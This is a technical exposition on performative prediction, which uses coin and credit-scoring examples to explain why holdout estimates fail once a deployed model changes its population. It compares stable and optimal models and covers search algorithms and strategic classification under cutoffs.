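The holdout column is the same for both values of ε. While θ = 0 is in use, the term εθX is zero, so the holdout has the same distribution whether ε is 0.2 or −0.2. No procedure that uses only the holdout can therefore distinguish the two cases, however large the holdout is. The performative risk of θ = 1/3 is 0.183 in one case and 0.272 in the other, so any single estimate must be wrong by at least 0.044 in one of them. An evaluator minimizes the larger of the two possible errors by reporting the midpoint, 0.228, which is the ordinary holdout risk. Doing better requires knowledge of how the population responds,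 which is available in some applications. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the data available under the current model generally contain no information about how any other model would perform after deployment.

### What a larger holdout changes

For θ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the deployment shift is 0.016. With a holdout of 10,000 tosses and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.0136 for a single test. An evaluator who expected a loss of 0.210 and later observed 0.194 might attribute most of the gap to chance. The Hoeffding margin is loose here, though, and the true sampling margin is about 0.004. With a million tosses, the Hoeffding margin shrinks to 0.0014. The shift is still 0.016, almost twelve times the margin, so the performative risk is far outside the evaluator's confidence interval.

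More data can even lead to worse decisions. Suppose the evaluator deploys whichever of θ = 0.2 and θ = 1/3 has the lower average loss on the holdout. With 10 tosses, the evaluator picks the model that is better after deployment about 38% of the time, through sampling luck. With 100 tosses this happens about 8% of the time, and with 1,000 almost never. A larger holdout more reliably identifies the better model for the old population, which in this example is the wrong model to deploy.

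The ranking doesn't reverse in every responsive population. If μ stays at 0.2, it reverses for these two models only when ε is above 0.125. Below that, the losses measured on the holdout are wrong, but they still rank the models correctly.

### Ordinary distribution shift

Machine learning researchers knew long before 2020 that the data a model is used on may differ from the data it was tested on. Perdomo and colleagues describe performativity as a form of this distribution shift, and they went through a published table of concept drift applications and marked those where the model itself can cause the drift. Fraudsters, for example, adapt to the system that detects them. Police patrols go to places where a model predicts crime, and deter it there. An online game that picks a computer opponent to match a player's record changes that record. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues observe in *Identifying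 Predictions That Influence the Future* that work on drift in data streams often assumes that the deployed model plays no part in it.

When a population drifts for outside reasons, the new population is the same for every candidate model, so one fresh sample can rank them all. In performative prediction, the new population depends on which candidate is deployed. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) calls the absence of a fixed data distribution the main characteristic of these problems.

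Fraud detection shows why a fresh sample isn't enough. Suppose a company has one filter that blocks large payments and another that blocks foreign payments. While the first filter is in use, fraudsters switch to small payments, many of them foreign. A sample from this period makes the first filter look weak and the second look strong. If the company then deploys the second filter, fraudsters may switch to large domestic payments, and the filter would catch less fraud than the sample suggested.

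We can make the same comparison exactly with the coin. The table gives the risk of two models on samples from three periods, again with ε = 0.2.

| Model in use when the sample is drawn | Risk of θ = 0.2 | Risk of θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.210 | 0.228 |
| θ = 0.2 | 0.194 | 0.201 |
| θ = 1/3 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

After deployment, θ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.194 and θ = 1/3 has a loss of 0.183. These losses are in different rows, and θ = 1/3 does not beat θ = 0.2 in any row. An evaluator who deploys θ = 0.2, draws a fresh sample and compares the models on it will therefore still prefer θ = 0.2. Kehrenberg and colleagues picture all such risks as a surface, with the model under test on one axis and the model in use on the other. A sample from one period covers only one slice of the surface, but the performative risks lie along the diagonal, where the two models are the same.

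Kehrenberg and colleagues also compare the problem to a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns what each slot machine pays only by playing it. The comparison isn't exact, because a deployment produces a sample of the new population as well as a payoff, and the evaluator can score every other model on that sample. Perdomo and colleagues note a similar link to reinforcement learning, where an agent's policy determines which situations it encounters, so records collected under one policy may contain few of the situations that another policy would lead to.

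Most real populations change for both kinds of reason. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model this with a mixture. In period t, the population after deploying θ is

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

where P_t is a population that changes for outside reasons and α_t is its share of the total. If α_t is 1, the problem is ordinary distribution shift, and if α_t is 0, it is the original version of performative prediction. Risk is an average over the population, so the risk of θ splits in the same proportions. A fresh sample from P_t would serve for every candidate. The part of the risk that comes from D(θ) still requires a different population for each one.

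The problem affects a decision only if enough of the population responds to the model. If some of the coin's tosses keep the old 70% and 30% probabilities whatever the forecast, and the rest respond to it, the ranking of θ = 0.2 and θ = 1/3 reverses only if more than 62.5% of tosses respond.

There is good evidence that model rankings survive ordinary changes of dataset. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Thresholdout paper and the first paper on performative prediction, reviews it in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Accuracy scores usually don't carry over from one image dataset to another, but the order of the models largely does. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot that matched the size of ImageNet, the main image recognition benchmark of the 2010s, but was otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the leading ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch,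 the ranking was the same.

The coin example shows that rankings are not always as robust to deployment as they are to a new dataset. In the image studies, every model faced the same new dataset, and deploying a classifier doesn't change the photographs it classifies. These studies therefore support trusting a ranking when conditions change for reasons other than the model's deployment, but they don't test models that each produce their own population.

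Some benchmarks do change in response to models. In a dynamic benchmark, data collectors look for examples that the current model gets wrong and add them to the data for the next round, so the test gets harder as models improve. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt developed a theory of such benchmarks and found practical limits to how much progress they can drive. The Max Planck Institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* summarizes these limits as a risk of stalling after a few rounds. Even without stalling, a dynamic benchmark wouldn't estimate performative risk, because collectors choose new examples that the last model found difficult, and there is no reason to expect these to match the population that the next model would produce.

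### Goodhart's law

Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that performative prediction is not Goodhart's law under a new name, citing drivers who crowd onto a recommended road. The coin is an even clearer example because it has no stake in its forecast. Goodhart's law would also suggest that the models do worse after deployment than in the test, but with ε = 0.2 both new models do better.

When Goodhart's law does apply to model testing, it can refer to two different problems. Hardt's 2025 book, also titled *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cites the law to warn against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement. Model builders compete for a high score and may overfit the test set, which makes the holdout error a less accurate estimate of error on a population that hasn't changed. A reusable holdout can limit this problem. The other problem is deployment shift,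 which occurs when loan applicants adjust their records to suit a credit model and so change the population. A bank can have either problem without the other. If it responds to gaming by applicants with stricter control over its holdout, it will get a more accurate estimate of the model's error on applicants as they behaved before the model came into use.

### Where the guarantee still applies

A holdout is a valid test for the population it came from, so the bank can get a guarantee about PR(θ) by deploying θ first and drawing the holdout afterward. The new sample comes from D(θ), so it estimates Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is the performative risk. The deployment shift is zero because the model being tested is the one in use. In the coin example, an evaluator who deploys θ = 0.2 and then draws 10,000 new tosses will get an estimate within about 0.0136 of 0.194, with 95% confidence. However, this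 method exposes people to the model before anyone knows its risk.

The bank can also reuse this new holdout adaptively, with Thresholdout or a similar procedure, as long as θ stays in use and outside conditions don't change. Analysts can check how the model does on first-time borrowers, look at the results and then check first-time borrowers under 30. They can also score other models on the same data. In the second row of the coin table, for example, θ = 1/3 has a risk of 0.201. This would be its risk if the population stayed as θ = 0.2 had made it. Such comparisons show whether the deployed model is performatively stable, but not what would happen if the bank deployed θ = 1/3.

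When the bank deploys another model, a new period begins and the bank needs another holdout, which starts with a full budget. Earlier answers may have influenced the choice of model, but the bank draws the new applicants after making that choice, so the analyst hasn't yet learned anything about the new sample. The chances of failure add up across periods, so if the bank wants 95% confidence in all its answers over ten periods, it can allow each holdout a failure probability of 0.5%.

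The old holdout is still useful. It is a valid test of any model whose predictions nobody acts on, such as a credit model that runs in the background while the existing one sets interest rates. Grunberg and Modigliani's private predictions were of this kind. The old holdout can also rank candidates that would all lead to the same population. If a bank's interest rates depend only on whether an applicant's forecast is above or below 20%, and applicants react only to the rates, two models that agree on which applicants fall above and below 20% have the same effect on the population. A fresh sample taken after either model goes into use is then a fair test of both.

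## Stability and optimality as targets for a deployed model

After measuring a deployed model's performative risk, a bank can judge the model against two targets, performative stability and performative optimality. The stable and optimal models often differ, and data from a single deployment is enough to verify stability but not optimality.

### Defining the two targets

Both definitions use Risk(θ, D(φ)), the risk of model θ on the population that model φ produces, which researchers call the decoupled performative risk:

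- θ is stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every model θ′.
- θ is optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every model θ′.

The definitions differ only in the population on which the rival θ′ is evaluated. Kehrenberg and colleagues picture these risks as a surface. An optimal model is at the lowest point on the surface's diagonal, while a stable model is at a point on the diagonal that is also the lowest in its slice. There can be several stable models, or none.

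*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) relates the two targets to game theory. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, because it is the best response to the current population. An optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player moves first and takes into account how the other will react.

The coin example with μ = ε = 0.2 shows the difference. When φ is in use, the probability of heads is ½ + (0.2 + 0.2φ)X, so

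Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 0.25 − 2(0.2 + 0.2φ)θ + θ²

For a fixed φ, the best model is θ = 0.2 + 0.2φ. A stable model must be the best model for its own population, so θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, and θ = 0.25. Setting φ = θ before minimizing the loss gives the optimal model, θ = 1/3. Perdomo and colleagues give the general formulas, μ/(1 − ε) for the stable model and μ/(1 − 2ε) for the optimal one.

| Model in use | Risk of θ = 0.25 | Risk of θ = 1/3 | Best model for this population |
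|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 0.1875 | 0.1944 | 0.25, with a risk of 0.1875 |
| θ = 1/3 (optimal) | 0.1792 | 0.1833 | 0.267, with a risk of 0.1789 |

The optimal model has the higher risk in both rows, yet its performative risk is lower, at 0.1833 compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. If an evaluator deploys the optimal model and then refits it, switching to θ = 0.267 appears to lower the loss from 0.1833 to 0.1789. But deploying the new model makes the coin less one-sided, and the loss rises to 0.1860. Routine retraining therefore leads away from the optimum in this example.

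In the bank example, the gap is wider. The performative risk is 0.15 + 0.2θ, so the stable forecast, 0.30, has a risk of 0.21. The optimal forecast is zero, with a risk of 0.15, although 15% of applicants then default. It is wrong on average, but its risk is lower because low interest rates prevent defaults and so make outcomes easier to predict.

### How far apart the targets can be

The two targets coincide when the population doesn't respond to the model, and they are often close when it responds weakly. In the coin example, the difference in performative risk is μ²ε² / ((1 − ε)²(1 − 2ε)), which shrinks roughly with the square of ε. It is 0.0042 for ε = 0.2 and 0.0001 for ε = 0.05.

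Perdomo and colleagues proved a general bound on the distance between the models themselves. It assumes that the distribution map has sensitivity ε, that the loss is L-Lipschitz in the data, and that the loss is γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upward in θ at least as sharply as (γ/2)‖θ‖². Under these assumptions, every stable model θ_S and every optimal model θ_O satisfy

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

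To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. The stable model has the lowest risk on its own population, so strong convexity implies that the optimal model's risk there is higher by at least γd²/2. But when each model is evaluated on the population its own deployment produces, the optimal model's risk is no higher than the stable model's. Moving the optimal model from the stable model's population to its own must therefore lower its risk by at least γd²/2. By the Lipschitz bound on deployment shift, this move can change the optimal model's risk by at most Lεd. Hence γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

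For the coin, γ is 2. If the evaluator considers only θ from 0 to 0.5, so that every forecast is a valid probability, L is at most 1. The bound is then 0.2, while the actual distance is 1/12 (about 0.083). A similar argument in the same paper bounds the difference in performative risk, but much more loosely. For the coin, that bound is 0.44, which is about a hundred times the actual difference and larger than any risk in the table. The theorem supports using a stable model in place of an optimal one when ε is very small, but gives little support for doing so at moderate values.

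### Populations with poor stable models, or none

Some populations have no stable model. An example is the drivers who all take the side road when the forecast chance of it being full is below 50%, and all avoid it otherwise. Perdomo and colleagues analyze the same kind of jump in behavior under squared loss. Retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1, with a loss of 1 each time. An optimal model still exists, at θ = ½, with a performative risk of 0.25.

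Sudden jumps like this can occur whenever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Randomizing helps, as in Perdomo's earlier work. A random mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. For the drivers, a fair coin toss between θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.499 has a loss of 0.2505, and the best single model for the same data, θ = 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within 0.0005.

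Farina and Perdomo prove that such mixtures exist for every distribution map, however abruptly the population reacts. The main requirement is a no-regret algorithm for the loss, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Such algorithms exist for all the usual convex losses. The mixture in the example is also close to optimal, but Farina and Perdomo note that this doesn't hold in general.

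Even a unique stable model can be the worst choice. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove this with a loss of the form −βθz + (γ/2)θ², where deploying θ makes every outcome z equal to εθ. Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8. The best model for outcomes equal to z is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 and the process converges to zero. The performative risk is −0.8θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at zero. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the stable model has a risk of 0 and the optimal models have a risk of −30. This difference grows without bound as the range widens.

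The distance bound does not help detect this. In this example L grows with the range of θ, and when every model is within 10 of the stable one, the bound is 16, so it rules out none of them.

That loss function is artificial, but two other examples by Miller and colleagues use ordinary squared loss. In one, deploying the forecast θ leaves the average outcome at 10 but raises the standard deviation to εθ. Refitting returns 10 however large ε is. With ε = 1 and a loss of ½(z − θ)², the stable model's performative risk is 50. The optimal model forecasts 5, which is too low on average, but it makes outcomes less volatile, which reduces the risk to 25.

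In the other example, the average outcome for a person with feature x exactly equals the forecast, θx. Every model is then stable, because refitting returns whichever model is in use, so an evaluator can't use stability to choose between models. Only θ = 0 is optimal, because the outcomes spread out more as the forecast rises. Miller and colleagues consider partly self-fulfilling forecasts common in practice, and give the example of a student who stops studying because a model predicts a poor exam result.

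### What data from a deployment can verify

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple check for stability, which is to collect data while the model is in use, fit the best model to those data, and see whether it beats the one in use. If the evaluator deploys θ = 0.25 and observes 10,000 tosses, the refitted value will usually fall between 0.24 and 0.26, which is consistent with stability. If the evaluator deploys θ = 0.2 instead, the refitted value will be near 0.24, with a margin of error of about 0.009, which will show that the model isn't stable. With only 100 tosses, the margin is about 0.09, so the evaluator can't distinguish the two cases. The evaluator should compare the two models' losses on new data held out from the refitting.

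No similar check exists for optimality. The table below shows three coins that produce identical data when θ = 0.25 is in use. Each then lands heads with probability 75% when X is +1 and 25% when X is −1.

| Coin | Stable model | Optimal model | Performative risk of θ = 0.25 | Performative risk of θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.1875 | 0.183 |
| μ = 0.25, ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.194 |
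| μ = 0.3, ε = −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.214 | 0.1875 | 0.206 |

The model θ = 0.25 passes the stability check for all three coins, but it is optimal only for the coin that doesn't respond to the model. Switching to θ = 1/3 would lower the loss for the first coin and raise it for the other two. The evaluator can't tell which coin they have from more tosses under the same model, as with the earlier holdout from θ = 0.

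Evaluators can now also attach a margin of error to an estimate of the stable model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) starts from a confidence region for the model that a given number of retraining rounds would reach with unlimited data. It then widens the region to cover the remaining distance to the stable model. When retraining converges, that distance shrinks by a constant factor each round. For the coin, the factor is 0.2, so if the starting model was within 0.5 of the stable one, four rounds leave a distance of at most 0.0008. With 10,000 tosses per round, sampling error adds about 0.009. The calculation requires a value or an upper limit for ε, and the region gives no information about where the optimal model lies.

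### The arguments for each target

Perdomo and colleagues value stability because a stable model fits the outcomes that follow from acting on its forecasts, not just past outcomes as an ordinary model does. Stability also removes the need for retraining, which would return the same model. Farina and Perdomo add that stability prevents a feedback loop in which each update changes the population and so prompts another update. These advantages are useful to an organization that finds new deployments expensive. An organization can also check for stability using data it already collects.

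Researchers who prefer optimality argue that a model should minimize performative risk because that is the risk a decision-maker actually incurs. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write that a focus on stable models "misses the primary objective of model training." Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an online echo chamber, who hears only agreement and cannot tell whether outsiders would agree. Their examples make the comparison a serious objection to treating stability as evidence of low risk.

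However, optimality has its own weakness, because a model can lower its performative risk without forecasting better. In the coin example, the stable model has no forecast error, so its risk of 0.1875 comes entirely from the coin's randomness. The optimal model has a forecast error of 0.0044 but lowers the coin's randomness to 0.1789. That may be harmless for a coin, but a lender could lower its loss in a similar way by making some borrowers more certain to default. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that in lending and election forecasting, the loss function has to weigh accuracy against the model's effects on people. Otherwise, the optimal model may not be the one an evaluator should want.

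Some definitions of the loss remove this conflict. If we score the coin's forecasts only on their distance from the true probability, θ = 0.25 is both stable and optimal. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves a related result for forecasts that depend on the action taken. For example, a bank could forecast an applicant's default probability at each interest rate instead of giving a single probability. Under a risk that measures how far these forecasts are from the true probabilities, a single refit gives a model that is both stable and optimal. The bank would need enough data on comparable applicants at each rate. If applicants also react to the forecast itself, a forecast for each rate does not capture the whole effect.

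Researchers also defend stability as easier to achieve, and it usually is when the population responds weakly to the model. Retraining converges to a stable model when εβ/γ is below 1, where β limits how fast the slope of the loss in θ changes as a data point moves. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. The result holds even for a squared loss and a population that shifts linearly with the model. It concerns the worst case for models with many parameters, so an evaluator whose model has only one parameter can still search by trial.

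Finding an optimal model is no easier in such cases. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard for classifiers that people try to game. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that even finding a model that no small change would improve is hard in a similar sense. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures avoid the difficulty for stability, because the hardness results apply only to single models.

Both targets can also change over time. Lee and Zrnic measure a learner's accumulated shortfall separately for each target in their partly responsive populations. Suppose half of the coin's tosses ignore the forecast, and outside events weaken the link between the feature and the outcome in those tosses from 0.2 to 0.1. The stable model then falls from 0.22 to 0.17, and the optimal model from 0.25 to 0.19. An evaluator who verified either model before the change would have to repeat the verification.

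### Searching for the optimum in small steps

An evaluator who chooses optimality has to find the model with the lowest performative risk. This is much easier if the performative risk is convex, because a model that no small change can improve is then the best model overall. But the performative risk can be non-convex even when the loss is convex, because the population also changes with θ.

Miller and colleagues found a condition that is enough when combined with a limit on ε. They call it mixture dominance, and it concerns any fixed model's risk on different populations. Take two models, θ and θ′, and a third whose parameters are halfway between them. The fixed model's risk on the population that the halfway model produces must be no higher than the average of its risks on D(θ) and D(θ′), and the same must hold for every other weighting. If the loss is also γ-strongly convex and β-smooth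 in the data, the performative risk curves upward at least as sharply as (λ/2)‖θ‖², with

λ = γ − 2εβ

The performative risk is therefore convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit below which retraining converges. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey prints the constant as β − 2εγ, which appears to swap two symbols. When ε is zero the population doesn't respond, so the constant should be γ, the curvature of the loss.)

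Mixture dominance holds for the coin and the bank because the probability of the outcome is linear in θ. Both also have γ = β = 2. For the coin, ε = 0.2 gives λ = 1.2, which is the second derivative of its performative risk, 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ². For the bank, ε = 0.5 gives λ = 0, so its performative risk is a straight line.

Above this limit, the performative risk can be concave, bending downward everywhere, even though the loss is well behaved and retraining still converges. Perdomo and colleagues prove this with a variant of the coin example. Suppose μ = −0.1, ε = 0.8, and the evaluator allows only θ from 0 to 0.5. The performative risk is 0.25 + 0.2θ − 0.6θ², which rises from 0.25 at θ = 0 to 0.267 at θ = 1/6 and then falls to 0.20 at θ = 0.5. An evaluator who starts at θ = 0.1 and lowers the risk in small steps will end at θ = 0 and miss the better model at θ = 0.5. Retraining also ends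 at θ = 0 from any starting point.

A strong response doesn't always cause this problem. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a model forecasts an election margin, and the forecast shifts the margin by an amount linear in θ. The forecast error is then also linear in θ, so its square is convex no matter how strong the effect is. The coin differs because a more extreme probability also makes its outcomes less random.

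Even when the performative risk is convex, the evaluator still needs to know which changes to the model would reduce it. The slope of the risk combines the effect of changing the forecasts while the population stays fixed and the effect of moving the population while the forecasts stay fixed. The evaluator can estimate the first effect from the current deployment's data, but not the second. Methods that retrain on each new population leave out the second effect, so they can stop at a stable model that isn't optimal.

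Izzo and colleagues estimate the missing part of the slope by comparing deployments. Suppose the evaluator deployed θ = 0.2 and then θ = 0.25, and estimated from the tosses that the strength of the link between the coin's feature and its outcome was 0.24 and then 0.25. The strength rose by 0.01 while θ rose by 0.05, so it changes at a rate of 0.2. The second part of the slope at θ = 0.25 is therefore −2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.1. The first part is zero because the model is stable, so the total slope is −0.1 and the evaluator should increase θ. With accurate estimates and suitably small steps, repeating this calculation leads to θ = 1/3.

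The method assumes that the evaluator knows the general form of the population's distribution and has to estimate only a few quantities that vary with θ. It also requires at least as many earlier deployments as the model has parameters. Dividing by a small change in θ magnifies sampling error. With 10,000 tosses from each of the two deployments above, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.12, more than half the true value of 0.2. Comparing θ = 0 with θ = 0.5 instead reduces the standard error to about 0.012. But larger steps expose people to models that may be much worse, and they give a less accurate slope when the response isn't linear.

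More general search methods, which assume no form for the distribution, deploy slightly altered versions of the current model, measure the performative risk of each, and move toward the better ones. To get within Δ of the optimum in a convex problem with d parameters, they need on the order of d²/Δ² samples. Miller and colleagues tried one in a credit-scoring simulation where applicants alter their records to get better scores. When applicants responded weakly to the model, the method found more accurate models than two gradient methods designed to reach stable ones, but it hadn't fully converged after a million samples. It failed, despite extensive tuning, when the response was very strong.

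### Ruling out models without deploying them

When the performative risk isn't convex, the evaluator has to explore more widely. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, treat this as a form of bandit problem in which each deployment costs something if the model isn't optimal. Their method exploits the fact that the evaluator can score every other model on the sample from one deployment. The Lipschitz bound on deployment shift then limits each untried model's performative risk:

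Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Lε‖θ − φ‖ ≤ PR(θ) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) + Lε‖θ − φ‖

If the lower limit for one model is above the upper limit for another, the evaluator can rule out the first without deploying it.

In the earlier coin example, with μ = ε = 0.2 and θ from 0 to 0.5, L = 1. The evaluator doesn't know μ but knows that ε is at most 0.2. The evaluator deploys θ = 0.25 and collects enough tosses to ignore sampling error. This model's performative risk is 0.1875, and no other model has a lower upper limit on its risk. The table shows the limits for four untried models.

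| Untried model | Risk on tosses from θ = 0.25 | Margin | Limits on performative risk | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.200 to 0.300 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.210 | 0.030 | 0.180 to 0.240 | No |
| 1/3 | 0.194 | 0.017 | 0.178 to 0.211 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.200 to 0.300 | Yes |

The same calculation rules out every model below 0.05 or above 0.45. An ordinary bandit method couldn't rule out any other model after one deployment, because it would use only the value of PR(0.25), which is 0.1875, and the fact that nearby models have similar risks.

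Suppose the evaluator next deploys θ = 0.35 and measures a performative risk of 0.1835. The lower limits from the two deployments rule out all models below about 0.07 or above 0.39. They also rule out the models between about 0.23 and 0.27, including the stable model, because their performative risks are too close to 0.1875 to be lower than 0.1835. The optimal model, 1/3, remains a candidate.

The full algorithm works in phases, halving its error tolerance each time. In each phase it spreads a grid over the remaining candidates and deploys grid models in random order, each for long enough to make sampling error small. After each deployment it updates the limits for all models and removes those that can't be optimal, along with any grid models that have no remaining candidates nearby. The performative risk doesn't have to be convex or even continuous.

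However, the algorithm requires a valid upper limit on ε. If the evaluator in the example had assumed that ε was at most 0.05, they would have used the first deployment to rule out every model above 0.30, including the optimal one. As the three coins above illustrate, no amount of data from that deployment could have revealed the mistake.

The other obstacle is the number of deployments needed. After T deployments, the upper bound on the difference between the final model's performative risk and the lowest possible one shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(d+2)), where d measures how many directions the search has to cover and is at most the number of parameters. Halving the bound takes about 8 times as many deployments if d is 1, and about 4,000 times as many if d is 10. Jagadeesan and colleagues get a much faster rate when the population shifts by an unknown linear function of θ. The evaluator then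 only has to estimate that function, and the average excess risk over all deployments falls like 1/√T, however irregular the performative risk is.

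## Estimating deployed loss before deployment

An old holdout contains no information about how people will respond to a new model, but an evaluator may have that information from other sources. For example, a lender may know which entries in a credit record applicants can easily improve, and by how much. The evaluator can then apply the expected changes to the old records and estimate the model's performative risk before deployment.

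### Turning deployed loss into an ordinary query

Suppose that when θ goes into use, each record z from the old population D changes to r(z, θ), and that the evaluator knows the rule r. Drawing a record from D(θ) is then the same as drawing one from D and applying r to it, so

PR(θ) = the average of loss(r(z, θ), θ) over records z from D

*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) writes deployed risk in this form. It points out that the evaluator needs to know only how records change, because the sample supplies the distribution of the data.

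The following argument combines this formula with holdout theory and is not a theorem from their paper. For a given θ, loss(r(z, θ), θ) assigns one number to each old record. If that number always lies between 0 and 1, its average is an ordinary statistical query, and the evaluator can submit it to a reusable holdout such as Thresholdout. The training average must also use the changed records. The holdout's guarantee then applies to PR(θ) instead of Risk(θ, D), and the holdout doesn't need to be larger.

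The bank's forecast of 0.20 had a risk of 0.16 on past applicants and 0.19 after deployment. Suppose the bank knows that the higher interest rate will cause one in 16 of those who would have repaid to default, and will change nobody else's outcome. A past defaulter still has a loss of 0.64. A past repayer now has a loss of 0.64 with probability 1/16 and 0.04 otherwise, which averages 0.0775. Since 20% of past applicants defaulted, the query's average is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.0775 = 0.19. The same holdout now gives the deployed risk because the query averages each applicant's expected loss after deployment instead of the loss on their recorded outcome.

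The derivation has several conditions:

1. The evaluator knows the response, as it applies to the records in the holdout. This can fail if an earlier model has already changed those records. If many applicants raised their scores to exactly an old cutoff, the bank can't tell how much further each of them could go.
2. The loss is bounded. If it ranges from 0 to some number other than 1, the evaluator can rescale it.
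3. People don't interact. Each record's change depends only on that record and the model. Drivers violate this condition, because the best route for one depends on what the others do. So do applicants to a bank that approves the top 40%, because each applicant's result depends on how much the others improve their scores.
4. Nothing else changes. In Lee and Zrnic's mixture of responsive and outside populations, knowing r gives the risk on the responsive part only.

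If the evaluator assumes a rule r̂ that differs from r, the query measures the risk on the wrong population. For a loss that is L-Lipschitz in the data, the argument that bounded the deployment shift gives

|PR(θ) − A(θ)| ≤ τ + L × (the average distance between r̂(z, θ) and r(z, θ))

The last term now contains only the part of the records' movement that the evaluator got wrong, not the whole movement as it did when the evaluator ignored the response. If the higher interest rate actually pushes one in eight repayers into default, the default rate is 30% and the performative risk is 0.22, so the bank's estimate of 0.19 is too low by 0.03. If the bank had ignored the response, its estimate would have been too low by 0.06.

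Knowing how the population responds to deployment also helps in searching for the optimal model. Part of the slope of the performative risk comes from the population's movement, and Izzo and colleagues estimated that part by comparing several deployments. Cyffers and colleagues can compute it from a single sample if deployment adds a known shift to every record. In a Gaussian example, the variance of their estimate doesn't depend on the number of features, whereas the variance of the formula that Izzo and colleagues used grows roughly with the square of that number.

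### Applicants who respond to a cutoff

Strategic classification is the best-studied case of a response that the evaluator can calculate. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other may then alter their record at a cost. In its example, a school admits students by the number of books in the family home, which correlates with success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books and leave them unread. In the model, each person makes the least costly change that gets them accepted if it costs less than acceptance is worth, and otherwise changes nothing. The change doesn't affect whether the person is qualified.

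Suppose a bank approves applicants whose credit score reaches a cutoff, and every applicant is able and willing to raise their score by up to 20 points to reach it. A cutoff of 620 will then approve everyone whose original score was at least 600. The deployed error of the cutoff 620 is therefore the error of the cutoff 600 on past applicants, which the bank can estimate from an old holdout. If 600 was the best cutoff before applicants responded, 620 is the best one now, and it makes the same errors as 600 did before.

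Hardt and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for records with many features. It covers what they call separable costs, where the cost of a change is the new record's value minus the old one's, or zero if that is negative. The algorithm uses only old labeled data to calculate the error after people respond to each possible cutoff on this value, and returns the cutoff with the lowest error. By their formula, about 400,000 examples are enough to come within 0.1 of the best possible accuracy with 95% confidence. They warn that the guarantee weakens if people build many classifiers from the same data, and prove a stronger version that covers a whole class of classification tasks at once.

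For general costs, even approximating the best accuracy closely is NP-hard. This affects finding a classifier more than testing one, because an evaluator who can compute each person's best response can still score any given classifier on the old holdout.

They also tested the algorithm with a deliberately wrong cost function, using 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the tips were spam. The algorithm assumed a simple linear cost, but the simulated spammers responded to a cost with different weights and an extra squared-distance term. The algorithm still classified more accurately than a standard linear classifier, even when the spammers could change their tips only a little. Because the spammers' responses were simulated, the experiment tests only how well the algorithm tolerates errors of this kind, not whether real spammers behave like the model.

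### When the assumed cost is wrong

Other populations are much less forgiving. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study an evaluator who has to commit to a single classifier without any trial. They take two costs that differ at all in how they weight the features, and construct a population in which a perfect classifier exists for each cost. Yet any classifier that is perfect under one cost is wrong half the time under the other. (In the general theorem the two error rates are e and 1 − e, for any e up to ½. The printed version names the same cost twice in its last clause, apparently by mistake.)

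The cutoff example shows how a small error in predicting applicants' response can cause a large error in the estimated loss. Suppose half of the applicants are creditworthy and have an original score of 600, while the rest have 595. A bank that believes everyone can gain 20 points sets the cutoff at 620, expecting to approve only the creditworthy half. If applicants can gain only 19 points, nobody reaches the cutoff and half of the decisions are wrong. The Lipschitz bound doesn't rule this out, because classification error jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff.

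Deliberately overestimating how much people can change their records doesn't solve the problem. If the bank assumes a gain of 25 points to be safe and sets the cutoff at 625, it again rejects everyone when the true gain is 20. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld explain that some responses help the evaluator by letting qualified people correct a mistaken rejection, and a cautious guess can prevent those responses.

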